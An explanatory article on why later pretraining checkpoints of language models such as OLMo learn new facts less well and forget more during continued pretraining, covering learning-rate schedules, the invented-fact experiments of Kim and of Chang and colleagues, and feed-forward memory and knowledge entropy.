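# Why later pretraining checkpoints learn new facts worse and forget more

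## How language models are pretrained and then trained further

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further on smaller and more selected material. Along the way they save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and further training can start from any of them. Several studies since 2024 have found that, when trained further, late checkpoints learn new facts less well and lose more of their existing abilities than earlier checkpoints from the same run, even though the last checkpoint has processed the most text and usually predicts text best. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the amount of training and how much from settings that change during it.

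### Tokens, loss and the gradient step

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list that often has 50,000 or more entries. It uses numbers called weights to compute, from the tokens so far, a probability for each candidate next token. Developers measure a model's size by its number of weights, so a 7B model has about seven billion.

Suppose a text reads "The capital of Peru is" and the model gives the true next token, "Lima", a probability of 0.25. The token's log probability is the natural logarithm of 0.25, or about −1.39. A log probability of zero would mean certainty, and more negative values mean worse predictions. The training loss is the negative of the average log probability over the training text, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of choosing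 among four equally likely tokens. Small drops in loss can matter, since going from 3.0 to 2.7 lowers perplexity from about 20 to about 15. Researchers usually report the validation loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of training.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight the opposite way:

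new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.2000 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.1995. Most large models use a refinement of this rule, the AdamW optimizer. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives its update in two parts. The first replaces the raw gradient with a running average of recent gradients, divided by a running estimate of their size. The second, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The learning rate multiplies both parts, so cutting it to a tenth makes each step move the weights roughly a tenth as far.

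### The usual course of a model

Pretraining repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times, with next-token prediction as the only task. Pretraining took at least 90 percent of the computation for the base model in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). Mid-training follows, with the same task but a smaller mix of text that the developers select. For OLMo 2, they chose the better web pages, academic papers and synthetic mathematics problems. The learning rate falls to zero during this stage.

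Fine-tuning then uses a narrower set of examples, typically instructions with good answers. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Teams tend to pick the best-scoring model at each stage as the starting point for the next. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that the model that scores best after pretraining may not be the best one to fine-tune, so this practice doesn't guarantee the best final model.

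Continued pretraining means training an already pretrained model on new text, again with next-token prediction. One reason to do it is to teach the model about recent events. The training text of the first small OLMo model ends in February or March 2023, according to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B*, so the model cannot have learned about later events from it. Another reason is to teach the model more about a particular subject. A hospital, for example, might want a model trained on far more biomedical text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, imitate that case by training on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

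Starting again from random weights would meet both needs, but it is expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Olmo 3* that training their 32B reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining and the two stages directly after it took 47 of those days.

### Learning-rate schedules

Developers almost always change the learning rate during a run. They raise it from zero over the first few thousand steps (warmup) and later lower it, in current practice to between zero and a tenth of its peak. Lowering it usually improves the base model. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) trained its 7B model for a further 1,000 steps while reducing the rate to zero, and the model's perplexity and benchmark scores both improved.

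The cosine schedule has the shape of the downhill half of a wave. After warmup the rate stays almost level, then falls most steeply around the middle of the run, and flattens out again near the bottom. With a floor at a tenth of the peak, and leaving out warmup, the rate at step t of a planned T steps is

rate = peak × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T))]

Halfway through, that is 55 percent of the peak.

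In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate climbs, stays at its peak for most of the run, and comes down only in the last part. Yano and colleagues lower it linearly from the peak to a chosen floor. Cosine decay commits developers to a planned run length, whereas any checkpoint from the stable phase can become a finished model after a short decay. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives this as a reason for choosing the schedule. The model was trained on 43.5 billion tokens in the stable phase and 6.5 billion during the decay. Its developers also changed the data mix and lengthened the input texts when the decay began. The loss dropped, but they note that they can't tell from the curve how much each of the three changes contributed. The same problem affects any comparison of checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

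Throughout a cosine run, a later checkpoint has processed more tokens and also reached a lower learning rate, so either could explain a difference in its behavior. Linear decay creates the same problem. Kim and colleagues define the final stage of pretraining as the one with the most decayed learning rate, and place their initial and middle stages at around 20 and 50 percent of the schedule. If the learning rate falls linearly to a tenth of its peak, it is roughly 82, 55 and 10 percent of the peak at those three stages.

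The learning rate falls unevenly as the number of training tokens grows. For one official OLMo 2 schedule, *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) lists the rate at 99.9 percent of its peak after 40,000 steps, 96.6 percent after 300,000, 54.6 percent after 1.2 million, and 18.6 percent at the end. Two checkpoints from early in such a run can therefore differ a great deal in tokens but hardly at all in learning rate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses this nearly flat early period. It follows the OLMo 2 1B schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowers the rate to zero, and treats the result as close to a constant rate with a short decay.

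Further training also has its own learning rate. Someone who continues from a finished checkpoint can stay at the low rate where pretraining stopped or raise it again. In one continued-pretraining experiment, *FIRE* (2026) warms the rate back up from zero to its original peak. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) compares checkpoints from different pretraining steps and uses one fixed rate for the further training of all of them, so that their place on the original schedule does not affect how fast their weights change. The fixed rate cannot undo the effect that a falling rate has already had on the weights, which may include greater sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights change).

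### The OLMo models

Most companies that release a model publish only its final weights. Ai2 built OLMo so that outsiders could study the training process, and also released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The first OLMo models have a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, or about every 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Later training of the base model | Learning rate in pretraining |
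|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 trillion | none listed | linear fall to 10% of peak |
| OLMo 7B | 2.46 trillion | 1,000 steps, rate falling to zero | linear fall to 10% of peak |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | three runs of 50 billion, averaged | cosine over 5 trillion, stopping after 4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged | cosine over 5 trillion |
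| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | as for the 13B | cosine over 6.5 trillion, stopping after 6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion, then 50 billion with long texts | cosine over 5 trillion, second half stretched to 5.93 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | two merged runs of 100 billion, then 100 billion with long texts | cosine over 5.93 trillion, stopping at 5.5 |

These figures come from the three technical reports. The OLMo 2 totals, including mid-training, are 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens. A smaller OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights was trained on 4 trillion, according to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*.

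Published descriptions of the first OLMo 1B conflict. Its technical report says it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the model card says 3 trillion, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists a public checkpoint at 3.09 trillion. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a cosine learning rate schedule over 2 trillion tokens, while the technical report describes a linear one. The learning rate falls in both versions, but neither accounts for a third trillion tokens.

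Without public checkpoints, a group that wanted to compare ten stages of pretraining would first have to pay for a pretraining run. The public data matter about as much, because researchers need text the model has certainly seen to test forgetting and text it has not seen to test learning. Groeneveld and colleagues released enough to reconstruct every batch in order, so Kim and colleagues could take text from the first batch and know that all their checkpoints had processed it.

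Intermediate checkpoints are also available for models other than OLMo. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from Pythia, an older suite from 2023, and from Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the LLM360 project. The newest suite is Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, pretrained on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

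However, all the checkpoints from one released run share the same learning-rate schedule, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the number of training tokens from that of the learning rate. To separate the two, researchers have to pretrain their own models, which mostly restricts them to small ones. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did more than 80 pretraining runs for *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using models with 20 to 150 million weights.

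### Learning the new and keeping the old

Further training adjusts the same weights that produce a network's existing abilities. When those weights change a lot, the model can learn much but may also lose much of what it had. It keeps its abilities when they barely change, but then it learns little. This tradeoff is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. It predates large language models and also arises in networks that learn one task after another. Stability is how much of its earlier ability a model keeps. Plasticity is how well it learns something new, but papers that use the word measure at least three different things.

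Kim and colleagues give every checkpoint the same further training, which includes invented facts, and measure how much the log probability of the correct answers rises from its starting value. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) also fixes the amount of training, but measures the area under the validation-loss curve while a model learns Vietnamese. The area is smaller when a model learns faster or starts with a lower loss. Models that had just trained on English consistently did better, so this measure also reflects what carries over from earlier training.

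Han and colleagues measure a model's score on a task after fine-tuning it on that task. A model that was already good at the task can score high even if fine-tuning improved it little.

Watts and colleagues measure the trade-off between learning new data and retaining what was learned in pretraining. They fine-tune each base model many times with different settings and record each run's loss on the fine-tuning data and on pretraining text. They keep the runs that no other run beats on both losses, which form the Pareto frontier. This frontier shows the lowest loss on pretraining text that a model can reach at each level of new learning.

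An invented example shows how these can conflict. An early and a late checkpoint of the same model are each trained on new medical text at low, middle and high learning rates. Each cell gives the loss on the new text, then the loss on old text.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 6.0 / 3.00 | 4.5 / 2.70 |
| Low rate | 4.8 / 3.02 | 4.0 / 2.80 |
| Middle rate | 4.0 / 3.05 | 3.5 / 3.20 |
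| High rate | 3.5 / 3.15 | 3.3 / 3.80 |

At the middle rate, the early checkpoint's loss on the new text falls by 2.0, a third of its starting value, while the late checkpoint's falls by 1.0, or 22 percent. The early checkpoint is more plastic if plasticity is measured by improvement. The late checkpoint still ends with a lower loss, 3.5 against 4.0, because its loss was much lower to begin with. It has also forgotten much more, since its loss on old text has risen by 0.50, compared with 0.05 for the early checkpoint.

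Which checkpoint offers the better trade-off depends on how much new learning the user wants. For a target loss of 4.0 on the new text, the late checkpoint is better, with an old-text loss of 2.80 against 3.05 for the early one. For a target of 3.5, the early checkpoint is slightly better, at 3.15 against 3.20. An experiment that used only the middle learning rate would miss this reversal. Watts and colleagues vary the fine-tuning learning rate from one millionth to one hundredth, reasoning that a single fine-tuned model gives an incomplete picture of how well its base model can adapt.

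## New facts taught to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining

Kim and colleagues tested the first OLMo models by giving several checkpoints from the same run the same new facts and the same further training. Their last 1B checkpoint gained a quarter less on the new facts than the earliest one and lost almost twice as large a share of its benchmark score. An earlier experiment on OLMo checkpoints had found no such decline. The results conflict less than they seem to because the earlier experiment used gentler further training and tested no 1B checkpoints from the second half of pretraining.

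### The invented facts

To measure learning, researchers need facts that can't have been in any checkpoint's training data. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about fictional people, places and events. One passage describes a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. Each passage comes with 15 probes, sentences whose last few words test one fact. For example, one probe about political reform on Mars should end with "Zorgon's leadership". The probe score is the log probability that the model assigns to those last few words.

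Five of the 15 probes copy a sentence from the passage, and five paraphrase one. The other five test inferences that can only be made by combining several sentences. The mix is useful because training can make an exact sentence more probable without doing the same for the fact in other words.

Kim and colleagues extended the set to 130 passages and 1,950 probes. Seventy of the passages have ten paraphrased versions each, and they added one version of each passage to the training text every 160 steps. They added the other 60 passages only once each, in ten groups of six at different points in the run.

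### Four checkpoints trained on medical abstracts

The invented passages made up a tiny part of the further training, with 760 insertions against 204,800 sequences of PubMed text. Each checkpoint processed this text, about 210 million tokens, once. Kim and colleagues chose PubMed because much of it was new to the model. Names and terms from PubMed often had a higher perplexity under the last OLMo checkpoint than those from C4, a large collection of general web pages. The run took 1,600 steps, with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 5 percent of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

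The four 1B checkpoints come from steps 118,000, 369,000, 554,000 and 738,000 of pretraining. An OLMo batch holds 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so these checkpoints had processed about 0.49, 1.55, 2.32 and 3.10 trillion tokens. The last figure supports the model card, which says OLMo 1B was trained on three trillion tokens, over the technical report, which says two trillion. Chang and colleagues list the learning rate at three points of the same run: 0.000398 at 168 billion tokens, 0.000379 at 494 billion and 0.000230 at 1.5 trillion. These values fit a cosine schedule over about 3.1 trillion tokens with a peak of 0.0004, but not a linear decay. If the schedule was a cosine with a floor at a tenth of the peak, the learning rate at the four checkpoints was about 94, 55, 23 and 10 percent of the peak.

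Kim and colleagues define acquisition as the relative improvement in the average probe score:

acquisition = (score after − score before) / |score before|

The formula in their paper lacks the absolute value. Log probabilities are negative, so without it a gain would come out as a negative percentage, and the positive figures they report only make sense with it. Forgetting is the relative drop in average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

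forgetting = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

SciQ, ARC Easy and OBQA use science questions, and PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag test common sense. The starting scores in this table are calculated from the percentages and the scores after training, which the paper gives.

| OLMo 1B checkpoint (step) | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed (trillions) | 0.49 | 1.55 | 2.32 | 3.10 |
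| Probe score before | −0.376 | −0.372 | −0.373 | −0.371 |
| Probe score after | −0.281 | −0.280 | −0.293 | −0.301 |
| **Acquisition** | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Benchmark accuracy before | 60.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Benchmark accuracy after | 54.0 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| **Forgetting** | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |

All four checkpoints start from almost the same probe score, as expected for facts new to all of them. The decline in acquisition is therefore not a side effect of dividing by different starting values. The absolute gain also shrinks, from 0.095 to 0.070.

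The published probe scores are probably not natural logarithms, though. If they were, −0.37 would mean a probability of 69 percent, which is far too high for the name of an imaginary politician. *Train Once, Answer All*, which reuses four of the invented texts, describes the likelihood of its probe under OLMo 2 1B as very small. If the actual scale differs from the natural logarithm only by a constant factor, percentages calculated from the scores stay the same.

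On the benchmarks, the last checkpoint started 4.3 points above the earliest one and ended 2 points below it. Guessing would score about 33 on these six tests, so the forgetting percentages understate the damage. The earliest checkpoint lost 23 percent of its margin over guessing, and the last one lost 40 percent.

The 7B model showed the same pattern, acquiring less and forgetting more towards the end of its 557,000 steps. Pythia 1.4B instead acquired more with further pretraining, but its whole run used only about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo's. Kim and colleagues think that a network this early in training is still partly random and behaves differently. Acquisition in OLMo 1B also rises at first, and begins to fall only after roughly 118,000 steps. So the claim that more pretraining makes a model worse at learning facts applies, at best, after about the first half-trillion tokens.

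### How much depends on the new learning rate

Kim and colleagues repeated the 1B experiment with other settings. Each cell below gives acquisition, then forgetting, in percent.

| Further training | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.0001 | 21.6 / 2.4 | 23.0 / 3.2 | 23.7 / 4.6 | 22.6 / 7.3 |
| Rate 0.0004 (main setting) | 25.2 / 10.5 | 24.8 / 12.9 | 21.4 / 17.0 | 18.8 / 19.5 |
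| Rate 0.001 | 17.3 / 16.7 | 15.7 / 20.3 | 10.7 / 23.0 | 5.0 / 23.5 |
| Rate 0.0004, three passes | 28.8 / 14.8 | 28.0 / 17.4 | 25.9 / 20.1 | 24.5 / 23.1 |
| Rate 0.0004, batch of 2,048 | 8.9 / 2.2 | 7.8 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 5.5 | −92.2 / 44.9 |

This table gives stronger evidence that late checkpoints forget more than that they learn less. Forgetting rises in every row, and at the lowest learning rate the last checkpoint still forgets three times as much as the first. The decline in acquisition depends more on the learning rate. At 0.001, the last checkpoint learns less than a third as much as the earliest. At 0.0001, the decline almost disappears, and the last checkpoint learns slightly more than the earliest and only about one point less than the best.

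The main setting's learning rate of 0.0004 is also a bad choice for the last checkpoint. Lowering it to 0.0001 raises that checkpoint's acquisition from 18.8 to 22.6 percent and cuts its forgetting from 19.5 to 7.3 percent. For the first checkpoint, the same change reduces both learning and forgetting. If each checkpoint uses whichever of the three rates teaches it the most in a single pass, the gap in acquisition between the first and the last shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6. Comparing checkpoints at one shared rate can therefore favor those that happen to suit that rate.

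A possible reason is the jump in learning rate when the further training begins. The learning rate in pretraining was about 0.00038 at the earliest checkpoint and about 0.00004 at the last, so training at 0.0004 barely changes the rate for the earliest but raises it tenfold for the last. The earliest checkpoint learned the most at 0.0004, and the third, whose old rate was about 0.00009, learned the most at 0.0001. In both cases, the best learner was the checkpoint whose old rate was closest to the new one. This is only suggestive, because the differences at 0.0001 are small and the batches held 32 times fewer tokens than in pretraining, which changes the effect of a given rate.

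The collapse in the bottom row fits the same explanation. With 2,048 sequences in a batch, the run takes only 100 steps, so a 5 percent warmup lasts five steps. The last checkpoint ended with a benchmark accuracy of 35.6, close to guessing, while the three earlier ones were only slightly damaged. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to insufficient warmup. If they are right, the collapse is weak evidence of how well a late checkpoint can learn facts, although it does show how easily a large jump in the learning rate can severely damage one.

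The surrounding text also affects the gap in acquisition between the first and last checkpoints, which fell from 6.4 points to 3.4 when Kim and colleagues replaced PubMed with C4, a dataset that resembles OLMo's own training data. Every checkpoint learned the same invented facts better among PubMed's medical abstracts than among C4's web pages, but the benefit was large for early checkpoints and very small for late ones. This difference accounts for nearly half of the original gap. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar text makes a model learn more in general.

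### Facts that appear only once

Acquisition compares the scores before and after the whole run, so it reflects both how much the model gains when a passage appears and how much of that gain remains at the end. For checkpoints from the end of pretraining, acquisition was negative on passages that appeared only once, meaning that the model gave the correct endings a lower probability after the run than before it.

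Kim and colleagues conclude that later updates overwrote the new facts. The paraphrased passages returned every 160 steps, which renewed the gain each time, and they did better at every stage. Part of what looks like weak learning is therefore forgetting during the further training. But overwriting can't fully explain the results, because erasing a fact completely would only return its score to the starting value. A score below that suggests that the medical training also damaged something more general, such as the model's ability to predict encyclopedia-style prose.

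Gains of this kind also disappear in finished models. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) measured factual accuracy after each pass while training the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B and two Llama models on documents. With some training methods, OLMo's accuracy rose sharply, to as much as 49 percent after the second pass, and then fell within a few more passes. Perplexity kept improving throughout, so it did not reveal the drop. The experiment did not compare pretraining stages, but it supports the view that a single score at the end of a run can hide facts the model learned and then lost.

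### An earlier experiment that found no decline

Chang and colleagues measured the gain and the loss separately. They resumed pretraining OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimizer state and keeping each checkpoint on its original learning-rate schedule. They trained on Dolma, OLMo's own pretraining corpus, and inserted the invented passages into it. A third of the passages appeared ten times verbatim, a third appeared ten times in paraphrase, and a third appeared once. After 1,000 steps with insertions, they trained for another 1,500 without them.

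Their first measure, effectivity, is how much a probe's log probability rises from just before the model trains on the passage to its peak in the next 50 steps. Effectivity was about the same at all three stages. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to improve because later checkpoints are better models. The 7B model gained more from each passage than the 1B model did.

The second measure, retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains a given number of steps after the last peak. It falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the slope is the decay constant. With a constant of 0.25, the model loses another quarter of the total gain each time the number of steps increases tenfold.

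For the 1B model, Chang and colleagues give six such constants at 494 billion and at 1.5 trillion tokens, one for each combination of repeated or paraphrased passages with the three kinds of probe. Five are the same or lower at the later checkpoint. For example, the constant for paraphrased passages and paraphrased probes fell from 0.26 to 0.19. The sixth, for repeated passages and probes that combine several sentences from the passage, rose from 0.19 to 0.24. Most of the fits weren't possible at the 170-billion-token checkpoint because its behavior was too erratic.

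So forgetting did not generally get worse with more pretraining in this experiment, and learning did not get worse either. The two set-ups differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Kim and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text | PubMed abstracts | OLMo's own pretraining data |
| Learning rate (1B) | 0.0004 for every checkpoint | 0.000398, 0.000379 and 0.000230, each checkpoint's own |
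| Tokens per batch | 131,000 | 4.2 million |
| Total training | 210 million tokens | 10.5 billion tokens |
| Latest 1B checkpoint | 3.10 trillion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
| What counts as learning | gain left at the end of the run | peak gain after each insertion |

The studies' different latest checkpoints best explain why their results differ. Chang and colleagues tested 1B checkpoints from 494 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, close to the first two that Kim and colleagues used. Between those first two, acquisition in Kim and colleagues' study fell only from 25.2 to 24.8 percent, so the studies agree about learning over the range they share. Nearly the whole decline came later in pretraining, which Chang and colleagues did not test.

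The learning rate could also explain the difference on its own. Chang and colleagues did not raise the rate for their late checkpoints, except in one check with the 7B model. There, they trained all three checkpoints at a constant rate of about 0.0002, which was the average of the checkpoints' own rates and double the latest checkpoint's. They also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 to save computation. Effectivity again did not improve with more pretraining. The decay constants for the checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens were as follows:

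| Passages and probes (7B) | Own learning rate | Same constant rate, small batch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, exact sentence | 0.26, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Repeated, paraphrased probe | 0.24, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.30 |
| Repeated, combined facts | 0.18, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.25 |
| Paraphrased, exact sentence | 0.20, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Paraphrased, paraphrased probe | 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 |
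| Paraphrased, combined facts | 0.14, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.22 |

When each checkpoint used its own learning rate, the latest forgot repeated passages more slowly than the earlier two. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate, because the advantage disappeared when all three shared one rate. At the shared rate, the latest checkpoint forgot single-sentence facts faster than the earliest in all four comparisons, most clearly for exact sentences from repeated passages (0.35 against 0.29), but it forgot combined facts more slowly. The four single-sentence differences are in the same direction as Kim and colleagues' later finding, though they are modest and come from one model.

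A smaller batch by itself also speeds up forgetting. Chang and colleagues cut the batch to 128 while keeping each 7B checkpoint's starting learning rate. By their fits, the gain from ten insertions would then disappear after roughly two to nine billion tokens, compared with 70 billion to about a trillion at the full batch size. Kim and colleagues used even smaller batches, also of 128 sequences but with 1,024 tokens in each instead of 2,048. Their late 1B checkpoints lost the once-shown facts within 210 million tokens. Such conditions expose any weakness in keeping new facts, and they are also closer to how someone would update a model on a modest budget.

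Neither of the two studies, nor any other, has resumed training OLMo 1B from near its last step, with its own pretraining data and the low learning rate it had reached, and measured how well it learns invented facts. That experiment would show whether any of the decline remains when the learning rate doesn't jump and the text stays the same.

### Newer models

The finding about facts rests on two first-generation OLMo models. No published study appears to have repeated the invented-facts sweep on OLMo 2, Olmo 3 or another open model with many checkpoints, although suitable checkpoints are available. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 17 intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from step 1,000 to step 928,646, and an even longer series from all three training stages of Olmo 3. *LMEnt* (2025) presents 12 language models whose training data is labelled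 with every person, place or thing it mentions, and suggests that future work could use them to find the steps at which a model learns new knowledge most readily.

In a related experiment, *FIRE* continued training a language model from its best checkpoint and from steps 30,000 and 60,000, and the later starts led to higher validation loss. But these later checkpoints came after the model's validation loss had reached its minimum, whereas OLMo 1B was still improving on its benchmarks at the end of pretraining. The experiment also measured loss on new text, not knowledge of facts.

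*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares six finished models, each trained further on web pages from after its cutoff date and then tested with questions about recent news. OLMo 2 7B, with about 555 pretraining tokens per weight, improved by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.2 1B, with about 7,260, got worse by 0.01. The models in between mostly fall in order, apart from Llama 3.1 8B, which gained less than its ratio would predict. With six models, the correlation is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). The paper notes that the models differ in data and design, and that within a family the smaller model always has more tokens per weight. For most of the models, the comparison uses the best of several learning rates rather than one fixed rate, which removes one objection to the OLMo result but introduces several others.

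### The advice to start from the middle

Kim and colleagues recommend starting from a checkpoint about halfway through pretraining when teaching a model new knowledge. Results in their main setting support this advice, as the checkpoint at step 369,000 ends with the best probe score of the four and the best benchmark accuracy, 54.6 compared with 52.0 for the last checkpoint. Early checkpoints learn well but start out as weaker models, and late ones forget too much. The researchers say that how to define the middle precisely is still an open question.

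For this model, choosing the learning rate well matters more than choosing the checkpoint. Someone who has only the final weights, as is usual outside projects like OLMo, can raise the accuracy after training from 52.0 to 59.9 by lowering the rate to 0.0001. Switching to the middle checkpoint at the original rate would raise it only to 54.6. At the lower rate, switching to an earlier checkpoint improves the results much less. The middle and last checkpoints end with the same probe score, −0.287, and accuracies of 60.7 and 59.9. The checkpoint at step 554,000, three quarters of the way through pretraining, has a slightly better probe score than either.

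*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a newer version of this advice, based on the learning rate schedule instead of the midpoint. It recommends starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays. Its experiments used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with the decay in the last 10 percent of training. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 9.9 times as much specialized data to match their results for code, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 2.8 times as much for instructions. The experiments changed pretraining as well as the starting point, and they didn't test new facts, so they support the recommendation only indirectly. With such a schedule, a checkpoint from just before the decay has been trained on most of the tokens. If it learned new facts as well as a much earlier checkpoint, the number of tokens would not explain why later checkpoints learn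 them worse.

### Tokens and learning rate in a single run

The four OLMo 1B checkpoints can't be used to answer that question, because the number of tokens and the jump to the new learning rate increase together. From the first checkpoint to the last, the number of tokens grows about sixfold, while the learning rate before the jump falls to roughly a ninth.

The cosine curve falls unevenly, which gives a small amount of extra information:

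| Between steps | Tokens added (trillions) | Learning rate divided by | Change in acquisition (points) | Change in forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 and 369,000 | 1.05 | 1.7 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| 369,000 and 554,000 | 0.78 | 2.4 | −3.4 | +4.1 |
| 554,000 and 738,000 | 0.77 | 2.3 | −2.6 | +2.5 |

The first interval adds the most tokens but has the smallest drop in acquisition and the smallest proportional fall in the learning rate. This pattern fits a decline caused by the falling learning rate better than a steady decline with each added token. But it comes from three intervals in one run, and a per-token decline that starts only after about 1.5 trillion tokens would look the same.

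Despite those limits, the sweep rules out architecture, size and training corpus as reasons the last checkpoint forgets more than the first, because the checkpoints share all three. The effect is large enough to matter to anyone who trains a finished model on new text at a high learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the extra forgetting to learning-rate decay, and say that heavily trained models both learn new things and forget old ones more readily. The claim about learning contradicts Kim and colleagues' main result on acquisition, but it matches their run at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the first and forgot three times as much. Testing whether decay is the cause requires checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens with different learning-rate schedules.

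## The explanation from feed-forward memory, and the attempt to reverse the decline

Kim and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because a model comes to rely on a narrower set of the vectors that store its knowledge, so new text keeps changing the same vectors and erasing what they held. Their measure of how widely the model draws on these vectors falls during pretraining, and raising the activity of little-used vectors made the last checkpoint learn better. But the fall is small, and the argument connecting it to learning assumes a simpler optimizer than the one they used.

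### Feed-forward layers as memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

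They describe such a layer as a memory with thousands of entries. Each entry i has a key kᵢ and a memory vector vᵢ, both learned in training. For an input x, the layer computes a coefficient for each entry and adds up the memory vectors in those proportions:

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The product x · kᵢ is large when the input matches the key. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the function f sets negative numbers to zero, so an entry whose key doesn't match contributes nothing.

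Researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to text ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, a memory vector's highest-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's most activating passage in up to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

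However, a single entry rarely determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every entry in it. A fact is therefore unlikely to have its own memory vector, so "overwriting a vector" describes forgetting only loosely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value view as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer.

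### Knowledge entropy

Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its activity over these memory vectors. Kim and colleagues run pretraining text through a checkpoint and average the size of each coefficient over all the tokens. They use absolute values because OLMo's version of the layer can produce negative coefficients. Dividing each average by the layer's total gives a share pᵢ, and the shares in a layer add up to 1. Then

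entropy of a layer = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

and the knowledge entropy of the model is the sum over its layers.

In a layer with only four memory vectors, each has a share of 0.25 if their average coefficients are equal. If the averages are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| | Even use | Uneven use |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first vector | 0.347 | 0.250 |
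| Contribution of the other three | 3 × 0.347 | 3 × 0.230 |
| Entropy of the layer | 1.386 | 0.940 |
| e raised to the entropy | 4.00 | 2.56 |

The last row gives the effective number of vectors in use. All four vectors are active in the uneven layer, but it is as concentrated as a layer that uses about two and a half vectors equally.

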